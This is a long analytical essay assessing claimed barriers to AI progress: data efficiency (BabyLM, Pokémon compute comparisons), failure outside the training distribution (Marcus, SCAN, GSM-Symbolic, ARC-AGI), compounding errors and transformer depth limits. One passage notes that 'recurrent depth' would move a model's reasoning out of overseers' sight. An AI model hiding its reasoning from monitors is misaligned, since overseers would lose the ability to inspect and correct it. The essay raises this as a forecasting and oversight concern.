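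The main tracks of the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limit training data to 100 million words (Strict) or 10 million (Strict-Small). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. At first the rules limited only the size of the dataset, so entrants could train on it as many times as they liked, and in 2024 more passes gave better scores. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between computation and performance even with so little text. Since 2025 the rules have also capped the total number of words a model sees, including repeats, at ten times the size of the dataset, which in effect changed the unit from words available to words presented. Under that cap, the link between computation and performance was much weaker.

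*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as the far larger Llama 70B at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. All of them fell short of people on a broader set of language tasks. One prize-winning paper found that such models were well behind children at using context to work out what a speaker means (pragmatics).

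The organisers report the most important finding for the barrier claim only in passing. They had hoped to test the models by putting instructions and examples in the prompt, but models trained on so little text can't reliably learn that way. Earlier research found that the internal mechanisms for learning from a prompt develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. GPT-3 could learn this way, as shown by its addition scores when the prompt included worked examples. Large models therefore learn slowly at first and quickly later, and the slow learning seems to make the quick learning possible.

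On 8 September 2026, the best public score in Strict-Small was 42.25, from a model built by Qiushi Engine, an AI system that does research on its own. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports a score of 37.38 for the official GPT-2 baseline. The overall score averages nine measures, including how well a model predicts human reading times, so it is not a percentage of human ability. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists separate test results for ten leading entries, each trained on ten million words. They scored 67% to 73% on grammar, where guessing gets 50%. Their scores on everyday physical knowledge were 36% to 41%, close to the 37.5% expected from guessing.

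Children learn about objects more from seeing, touching and dropping them than from words. A word count leaves this experience out, so someone could argue that the child's real input is much larger than the model's. BabyLM has tried adding pictures, but no entry in its image track beat the baselines in 2024, and the only one in 2025 didn't either.

### Buying data efficiency with computation

Companies have mostly trained models when text was plentiful and computing was expensive, so they had little reason to use less text. Researchers have recently asked what happens when text is scarce and computing is plentiful, partly because spending on computing grows much faster than the supply of text.

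The obvious approach is to repeat the data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work in which repeating data for up to four passes was nearly as good as using new text, but the gains shrank quickly after that. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise the data and gets worse at predicting new text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found two ways round this, using only 200 million tokens of web text. The first is to penalise large values of the network's adjustable numbers about 30 times as strongly as usual, which discourages memorising. Bigger models then kept getting better, and the loss, a measure of prediction error, followed

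loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in billions. As N grows, the second term vanishes, so even an infinitely large model would stay at 3.43. The second way is to train many smaller models separately and average their predictions. This lowered the limit to 3.27. With both methods combined, the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to catch up.

That figure is an extrapolation to unlimited compute, but some of the gains are available now. When Kim and colleagues gave a pretrained model further training in mathematics, 4 billion tokens with their method beat 73 billion with the standard one. They also trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit. In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that a group of models trained on 100 million tokens matched the performance that normally takes a billion.

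A factor of ten is small next to 14,000, but people achieved it soon after they started trying. This suggests that part of the gap reflects which resources companies chose to save, rather than a fixed property of neural networks.

### Pokémon, with and without pretraining

In August 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a different unit, the computation each learner uses to reach the same performance. In a Planned Obsolescence post (2026) scoring some earlier predictions, Cotra noted that Anthropic's Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. Cotra argued in a footnote that computation is the fairest comparison, and thought the model seemed significantly more efficient on that measure.

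The calculation starts from two rough estimates: 10¹⁵ operations per second for the child's brain, and 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for a leading model. Fifty hours is 180,000 seconds, so the child uses

180,000 × 10¹⁵ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

Dividing by the computation needed per token gives 450 million tokens. If the model finished the game with fewer, it used less computation than the brain. Cotra gives no token count for the run, but to use 450 million in 50 hours the model would have to process 2,500 every second. An agent that looks at the screen, thinks briefly and presses a button probably uses far fewer, unless it rereads its whole history before each move. So the conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. If the true figure were a hundred times lower, the break-even point would be 4.5 million tokens, or 25 a second, and the model might well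 have used more computation than the brain.

Each learner also did computation before it started playing. Ten years is about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, so the child had used about 3 × 10²³ operations. If the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and training takes three times as many operations per token as running (the usual rule of thumb), the model had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 40 times the child's total.

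| What is counted | Child | Model | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of play | about 50 | about 50 | neither |
| Operations while playing | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹¹ per token | the model, if it used under 450 million tokens |
| Operations since birth or the start of training | 3 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ (assumed) | the child, by about 40 times |
| Words met beforehand | 20 to 70 million | trillions | the child, by over 10,000 times |

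Including evolution in the child's total might reverse the result again, but there is no agreed way to convert generations of animals into operations. The human genome also holds less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have passed on anything like the detailed knowledge in a web-sized collection of text.

Which row matters depends on the question. A cognitive scientist who wants to know how children learn should count everything. The second row is more relevant to forecasting what AI will do, because a company pays for pretraining once and then uses the model for millions of tasks. But the web is full of Pokémon guides, so some of what looks like fast learning in the second row may be recall from pretraining.

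### Two premises

The November 2025 essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes the strongest current case that inefficiency is a barrier. It puts the chance of artificial general intelligence before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first copied human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of total playing time, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast.

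The argument needs two premises:

1. Machines need far more data or experience than people to learn the same skill.
2. Nobody can supply the extra.

AlphaStar supports the first claim and is a counterexample to the second. It got the 60,000 years of practice it needed because a computer can play itself at any hour and the game's rules determine the winner. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, played 21 million games in training. Ye and colleagues calculate that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

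Programming and mathematics resemble board games in that a model can practise without anyone marking its work, because a computer can run code against test cases and a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof. The claimed barrier has failed in these fields. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system that beat the top human contestant at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics by 37 points, live and under the same time limits. Several AI systems got full marks at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and as Planned Obsolescence recounts, AI agents have settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples. These results refute the part of the 2025 essay's case in which it asked why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field,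 and guessed that a millionfold increase in scale might not be enough.

The second premise is more plausible for tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. The essay points out that almost no recordings of psychotherapy are available, important negotiations happen in private, and some tools appear in hardly any videos. It also argues that skills such as strategy keep changing, so old data becomes outdated and a slow learner never catches up. Progress has been slower in work that is harder to check. Cotra judged that AI was still very far from organising a wedding for 100 guests without help, and called AI agents' writing poor.

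Someone who believes in the barrier should expect that pattern, but other explanations also predict it. Cotra attributes the wedding example to unreliability and bad judgment, and companies have also put a great deal of effort into coding. Writing fits the premise particularly poorly. Models have plenty of good prose to learn from, so if they still write badly, they more likely lack a way to tell good attempts from bad ones than a supply of examples.

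AlphaStar doesn't settle the first premise, because it had no general pretraining. A better test would give a pretrained model a game it hasn't read about, the same practice time as a person, and no software built specially for that game. Cotra had set almost exactly this test for Slay the Spire 2, choosing the sequel because the web has more to memorise about the original. By August 2026, even with software tailored to the game, agents had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up, well below a top player with 50 hours of practice. This only weakly supports the first premise, because the agents had probably practised for far less than 50 hours.

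## Failure outside the training distribution

Cotra chose the sequel to Slay the Spire so that models would face something they hadn't read much about. Many critics think neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail on the rest, and that more data only enlarges the set of cases they handle well. This is the most ambitious of the barrier claims, because it would explain most of the other failures critics point to. It is also hard to test, since someone has to decide which cases resemble the training data.

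### Marcus and the odd numbers

The best-known version comes from Marcus (2018), whose *Deep Learning* lists ten weaknesses of the networks of the time. Marcus distinguishes interpolation, finding answers between known examples, from extrapolation, going beyond them. Networks could interpolate with enough data, but Marcus thought their inability to extrapolate caused many of their other weaknesses, such as their need for large amounts of data and how easily they could be fooled.

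The clearest illustration is an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, with one input and one output for each binary digit, and showed them only even numbers, such as 2, 4, 8 and 12. The networks correctly copied some other even numbers, such as 6 and 14, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, a network would answer 14. Adding more units or layers didn't help.

An even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output was off in every training example and the networks learned to leave it off. The training data fit both "copy the number" and "copy it but make the last digit 0", because the two rules give the same answer for every even number. People assume the first rule, but these networks always learned the second. Marcus granted that convolution, a design that reuses the same connections across an image, solves one problem of this kind, recognising an object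 that has moved, but he did not think it was a general fix.

In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), Gary Marcus concluded that "As yet there is no general solution within deep learning" to generalising outside the training examples, and that artificial general intelligence would need other kinds of methods. The first claim describes the state of the field in 2018, and nearly all of his ten headings include the words "thus far". The second is a barrier claim, but it has no date. Marcus suggests some challenges, such as a robot that assembles IKEA shelves from the instructions, but doesn't say whether success at any of them would change his mind.

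One passage was specific enough to be proven wrong. Marcus listed some easy questions, including whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that deep learning had little to offer such problems. Chatbots now answer them without difficulty. He had also considered training networks to predict the next frame of a video, which is similar to the next-word prediction used to train language models, and saw no progress there toward open-ended inference.

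Marcus's later versions of the claim are harder to refute. In his June 2025 essay about the Tower of Hanoi, he wrote that networks' generalisations "tend to" break down outside the training distribution. A single success can't refute a tendency, so to be falsifiable the claim needs to specify a failure rate and define "outside".

### Inside and outside a cloud of points

Geometry offers an exact definition. Treat each training example as a point whose coordinates are its measurements, such as the brightness of each pixel. The convex hull of the examples is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. A point x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the examples,

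x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A network interpolates when the new point is inside the hull and extrapolates when it is outside.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside. A simplified case shows why. To be in the hull, a point must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values on every dimension. If the n training points and the new point come from the same distribution, and the dimensions are independent, the chance of this is

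(1 − 2/(n + 1))ᵈ

for d dimensions. With 1,000 training points it is 99.8% in one dimension and 82% in 100. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour picture (32 × 32 pixels, three colour values each) it is about 0.2%. The true chance of being in the hull is much lower still, because the point must also be within range in every slanted direction. Pixels in real pictures aren't independent, which weakens the effect, but Balestriero and colleagues support their argument with experiments as well as theory.

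By this definition, an image classifier is extrapolating nearly every time, whether it labels ordinary holiday photographs correctly or gets strange ones wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise concludes that, for any data that varies in enough ways, generalising requires extrapolation even when the test and training examples come from the same source. The claim that a network "only interpolates" is therefore false of nearly every successful image classifier, and whether an input falls inside or outside the training data can't distinguish success from failure.

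Marcus's own experiment has this problem. Four-digit binary numbers are corners of a four-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners. So 6, which the networks copied, was outside the hull of 2, 4, 8 and 12, like every other new number. 6 differs from 15 in that 15 has a 1 as its last digit, which was always 0 in training. Marcus's idea of a "training space" works better if it means the cases that differ from the training examples only in ways that the examples differ from each other. That definition is easy to apply to four binary digits, but nobody can list all the ways in which texts differ.

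The hull should arguably be measured in the features a network extracts from a picture instead of raw pixels. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even with only 64 features. It also describes the extrapolation as limited in extent, which suggests that how far a point lies outside the hull may matter more than whether it is outside at all.

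Researchers often call a test out of distribution if its examples come from a different source or pattern than the training data. This definition works well when they control both the training data and the test. But a large language model's training data includes much of the public web and other material, and companies rarely disclose all of it. Outsiders therefore can't check how closely a question resembles something in that data. Once a failure becomes well known, a company can also add similar questions to the next model's training data.

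The claim that models fail outside their training distribution can be falsified only if testers decide what makes a question new before they see the model's answers. If they instead infer from a failure that the question was outside the distribution, and from a success that something similar was inside, they make the claim true by definition. Testers have tried to ensure that questions are new by holding out certain combinations of familiar parts, altering familiar questions, and inventing new puzzles.

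### Jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used held-out combinations in SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that they released in 2017 and published at a conference in 2018. The learner must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for language, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

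When the researchers held out commands at random, the networks got 99.8% right. In a harder version, the networks saw "jump" only on its own during training, but saw other verbs in all sorts of combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". This is trivial for a person who knows what "twice" means, but the best network got 1.2% right. Marcus quoted the conclusion that recurrent networks "fail spectacularly" when a task requires such skills.

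SCAN is an unusually clean test because the experimenters knew every example the networks had seen. Later systems solved much of it in quite different ways.

| Held-out commands | Recurrent networks (2018) | Language model with a special prompt (2022) | Meta-learning (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | at least 99% | over 99% |
| Commands with longer answers | 20.8% | at least 99% | 0% |

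Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google obtained the 2022 results with a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Their prompt contained 14 examples showing how to break a command into smaller ones and translate them one at a time. The result for "jump" is weak evidence, because the word appears in many sentences on the web and so was not new to a model pretrained on web text. The result for longer answers is better evidence. SCAN had been online for years, but the same model scored only about 16% with ordinary prompts, so it can't simply have memorized the answers. It could apply a general procedure to commands longer than those in the prompt, although people had supplied the procedure.

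Lake and Baroni produced the 2023 results themselves. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks and changed the meanings of the words from one task to the next, so the network got a lot of practice at learning a word and immediately using it in combinations. It made almost no mistakes with "jump" but got every one of the longer answers wrong.

A sceptic can say that this training only made new words part of the training distribution and didn't teach the network to extrapolate. That seems right, and it fits the experiment with odd numbers too, since networks in both experiments coped with the kinds of change they had practised. But this limitation makes a poor barrier, because developers can train for many kinds of change at once. People also get years of practice at using new words.

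The hybrid approach Marcus preferred also worked. In 2020, Xinyun Chen and colleagues scored 100% on SCAN with a network that operated a small symbolic machine. This supports the view that such hybrids are good at systematic tasks, but not that they are necessary.

### Five small kiwis

A tester can't keep questions out of the training data of a model that someone else has already trained, but can change questions the model has probably seen. If the model learned the method for solving them, changes that don't affect the method shouldn't lower its accuracy.

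In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems, into templates in which names and numbers could vary. They made 50 versions of each template, which gave them 50 new tests of 100 questions each.

Most models scored lower on the new tests. Google's small Gemma 2 9B model fell from 87% on the original 100 questions to an average of 79%, which suggests it had partly memorised GSM8K. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.2% on the full benchmark to 94.9%.

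The variation between the 50 tests, which the paper also treats as a sign of fragile reasoning, is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model had a 79% chance of getting each question right, whatever the names and numbers, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3. Random slips would explain that, without any special sensitivity to the wording.

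Accuracy fell much further when the questions included a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to 63% on such questions and that of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to 18%. Even showing a model several solved versions of the same question didn't fix the problem.

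Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as support for the hypothesis that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The results fit that hypothesis, but they also fit a model that has learned, correctly, that school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers. Some schoolchildren would surely subtract the kiwis too, but the paper gives no human scores for comparison.

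The newest model in the study, OpenAI's o1-preview, already weakened the case for a lasting limit. This reasoning model, released the month before, scored 77% on problems with the irrelevant clauses. That was still about 17 points below its ordinary score, but GPT-4o dropped 32 points.

A few months later, a harder version of the method still lowered reasoning models' scores. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made small changes to competition problems so that the original approach no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini fell by about 16 points and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Some of the changed problems may simply be harder, but the researchers also found models applying the old approach to the new problem, as we would expect if they relied partly on memory. Neither study supports a claim that models can solve only problems they have seen, and the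 full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were new, are strong evidence against it.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, took the third approach in 2019 with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. The accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows.

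Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has from early childhood, for example, that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. Every puzzle has a different rule and the official test puzzles are secret, so a system can't pass by looking up the answers.

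The ARC puzzles stayed hard for AI systems for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, says that the winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by having a computer search through combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, four years later, scored only about 5%, although it was far better than GPT-3 at almost everything else. In 2024, a technique called test-time training, which trains a network further on each new puzzle, raised the competition's best score to 53.5%.

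In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7% within the foundation's compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle.

Whether o3 refuted a barrier claim depends on which systems the claim covers. The foundation's report says that pretraining alone was never enough, and that models which answer without long reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. So the claim about pretraining alone has held up. But o3 did refute the wider claim that language models can't solve unfamiliar puzzles, because it is a language model with more training.

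### Why there were new versions

By then ARC-AGI-1 had known defects. The entries in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the secret puzzles, mostly by brute-force search, so about half of the test required little intelligence. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules. People need about 300 seconds on average for each puzzle, compared with 30 for those in ARC-AGI-1. Its makers tested the new puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure each one was solvable, though the average participant solved only about 60%.

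o3 got about 4% on the new version. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, put that year's winning competition score at 24%, for $0.20 a puzzle. Commercial models cost more and did better. At the end of the year ARC Prize (2025) listed 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle from the best of them, and 54% for $30 from a system that repeatedly checked and revised a model's answers. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

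ARC's makers think some of this progress came from practice. Developers can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and train on the solutions that check out, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received a grid of plain numbers and called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data. The public puzzles are meant for training, though, so the test doesn't show how much that familiarity helped.

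ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, not even a goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers also used a fairly precise test of whether a game was new compared with the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

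A system's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with first-time human players, so it gets little credit for trying everything. The best model scored 0.51% at launch. According to The Decoder, the makers said scores below 1% showed how far AI was from human adaptability.

### From 0.5% to 100%

That inference required the test to be fair, which depended partly on the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and stores its memory. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. A human player doesn't forget their thoughts after each move, so the comparison wasn't species-fair in Firestone's sense.

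In early July 2026 the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the model did about three times as well when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. That month Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with Claude models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). They had the models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what had happened so far.

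The secret games fell in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, with and without the company's own memory features. Three of them are:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

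With memory, the model did well even at the lowest setting, and each full run cost less than the equivalent run without memory. Much of the remaining failure under the standard harness therefore came from forgetting, not from an inability to work out an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize defends the standard harness, arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

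The newest results are higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the third version with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3%.

The foundation also runs competitions in which entries have to work offline on secret tests, so no company's model can have learned the questions from an earlier run. On 4 December it announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 got 72.56%.

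### Moved or sharpened

Three versions in seven years look like moving the goalposts. A fair way to judge is to check what the makers committed to before each result.

Chollet committed to little for the first version of ARC. He wrote in 2019 that a program that solved it at a human level could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, but he set no score or date. The 85% threshold for the main prize came in 2024. When o3 passed that level, at far too high a cost to qualify for the prize, Chollet said that o3 wasn't general intelligence and that ARC had never been meant as a final test for it. He added that general intelligence would have arrived when nobody could make tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

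In the same announcement, Chollet made a real prediction that o3 might score below 30% on the coming second version of the test, even with a great deal of computation. The scores a few months later were much lower than that, though for a version of o3 that used less computation. Chollet made the prediction before anyone ran the new test, and it could have proved wrong, so by Lakatos's standard it sharpened his claim.

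The third version does this best. Its report defines beating the test as matching people's efficiency, averaged over all the secret games, the first time the AI plays them. Its makers also expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize published the failed hypothesis along with the score, which few people who make barrier claims have done.

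The claim behind the whole ARC-AGI series is much harder to falsify. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence as "definitionally a moving target" that makes new versions necessary. The makers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so a low score at launch is nearly guaranteed whether or not there is a barrier. Forecasters learn more from how long the low scores last. The best model passed 85% after about five years on the first version, at most 15 months on the second and less than six months on the third.

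The report also restates the barrier as a claim that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". This contrast is overstated, since a person who knows no chemistry can't design a new drug by reasoning alone either. The games of ARC-AGI-3 were meant to need no specialised knowledge, so the results since September count against the claim unless its proponents can identify the knowledge the models used.

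The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. This is a moved claim until the makers state what score would count as invention.

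## Limits derived from proofs and trend lines

Some people who expect AI to hit a limit derive it from a theorem, or extend a trend line until it reaches an impractical number, instead of pointing to failures. These claims are easier to examine than most because a reader can list the assumptions and check each one. Even when the calculation is right, an assumption may fit real systems poorly, or stop fitting them a year later.

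### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who had predicted that no model trained on text would learn what happens to an object on a moving table, made a more general argument in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that each token is wrong with probability e, and that one wrong token ruins the answer. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

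(1 − e)ⁿ.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the underlying worry to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues. In training, a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes, so a small early error can lead it into situations it wasn't trained on. The formula also applies to the steps of a longer task.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
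|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

This is a good warning about long tasks, since a system that is 99% reliable at each step sounds better than it is. But it implies a barrier only if we assume that the error rate e is the same at every step, that nothing corrects a mistake, and that e won't fall much. The formula doesn't supply a value for e. A system finishes half of its tasks when they are about 0.69/e steps long, so cutting e to a tenth lets it finish tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

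The error rate did fall. GPT-5 completed 2,100 steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which it would have done only about once in 1.5 billion attempts at 1% error per step. Each step consisted of looking up a number and adding it to a running total. Models did each operation accurately over long stretches when tested on it alone, so the errors came from combining the two.

The error rate also isn't constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell too steeply for a fixed error rate, a worse result than LeCun's formula implies. "Beyond Exponential Decay" argues that the formula is too pessimistic because most tokens carry little risk. It cites a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could ruin an answer, a model with a 1% error rate per token would get 91% of 100-token answers right,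 not 37%. That estimate is probably too high, because a wrong digit can ruin a calculation even if it depends only on the line above.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* also points out that models do better when they answer a question several times and take the most common answer. It argues that if errors compounded uniformly, repeated attempts would only produce repeated failures. This doesn't follow, because if 37% of the attempts are right and the wrong ones all differ from each other, the right answer still wins the vote.

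The assumption that nothing corrects mistakes failed most clearly. MAKER completed a task of over a million steps by voting on each step. A formal proof is a harsher test because one invalid step spoils it, but a proof checker can reject that step and let the model try again. AI systems now produce such proofs for famous problems. In the blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow mentions a computer-generated, formally checked proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If a system makes errors at a rate of e per step and fixes a share c of them, its effective error rate is e(1 − c). A model that makes errors in 1% of steps but fixes 99% of them can do 10,000 steps as reliably as it could do 100 without corrections.

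A more recent version of the claim takes this into account. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) presents a theorem that, under assumptions it calls mild, the quality of a model's decisions decays exponentially over one unbroken chain of reasoning. It concludes that long reasoning must be divided into segments, with something to stabilise it between them. Pushkin and Abbé reached a similar view from experiments. They found that stability required dividing up the task, and argued that larger models make fewer errors per step but that the errors still compound.

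This is a moved claim. It is reasonable because it covers a narrower class of systems and explains why MAKER worked, but it rules out much less. An agent that saves notes, runs tests and starts over when something breaks is already outside that class. Forecasters would have learned more from tracking e and c across models than from the formula.

### One pass through the network

Other theorems concern what a network can compute, however well it is trained. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass the input through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer question gives each layer more to do but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations the network can perform in sequence stays the same.

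The obvious way to work out where five cups in a row end up after a list of rearrangements is to follow the list in order, which takes more steps the longer the list is. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers whose internal numbers have limited precision can compute, in one pass, only what a certain kind of very shallow circuit can. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't track the cups through lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any given transformer of this kind fails in one pass beyond some length. Michael Hahn's 2020 result about telling whether a string has an even number of ones doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but it covers a more artificial type of transformer, in which each unit of attention looks at a single position.

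A model escapes the limit by writing down the arrangement of the cups after each instruction, so the next pass has to apply only one more. With D layers and T written tokens, up to D × T layers can act one after another, and the model can increase T by writing more. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the question's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Their proof shows that suitable values for the network's adjustable numbers exist, but not that training will find them.

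Experiments fit this picture less neatly than they first appear to. In one comparison in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, none of the models could do even two steps of lookup and addition in a single turn without writing out their working, and all of them could when they wrote it out. But dozens of layers should be able to handle far more than two additions, so these models failed because of what they had learned, not because of the theorem. Anyone who cites the theorem to explain a failure should check that the task was long enough for it to apply.

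The assumption of limited depth has held up surprisingly well. *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that the company's most advanced models, including Astra, were less than twice as deep as GPT-4. Models have still improved a great deal since 2023, partly because they learned to write out their working, so a forecast based on depth alone would have underestimated their progress.

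Pachocki was responding to reports that OpenAI was testing "recurrent depth", in which a model runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. This would loosen the one-pass limit too, but it would leave more of the reasoning where people can't read it. So the theorem is useful for forecasting whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, rather than what the model can do. As long as depth stays fixed, a model must write down part of any very long sequential calculation, which gives its overseers something to inspect.

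### Questions designed to be missed

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that, for any list of language models a program could generate, there is a set of correct answers that makes every model wrong about something. To prove it, we can number the models and the possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.

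The proof works for any design and any amount of training because it defines the "correct" answers solely to differ from the models' answers. It still allows for a model that correctly answers every question a person will ever ask, which is also the weakness of Edmonds's argument that no intelligence is best at everything.

A second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed proof contains a slip. It pairs question k with the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model gets only one question. Pairing the questions with models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would repair the proof, because each model would then appear infinitely often, but it would not make the proof more relevant to real questions.

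Mohsin and colleagues also discuss facts that follow no pattern, such as specific dates, which a model can only memorise. A model of limited size can't hold an unlimited number of them. A forecaster can therefore check whether a model makes mistakes about obscure facts when it answers from memory, and fewer mistakes when it can look the facts up.

### The Ingenia theorem

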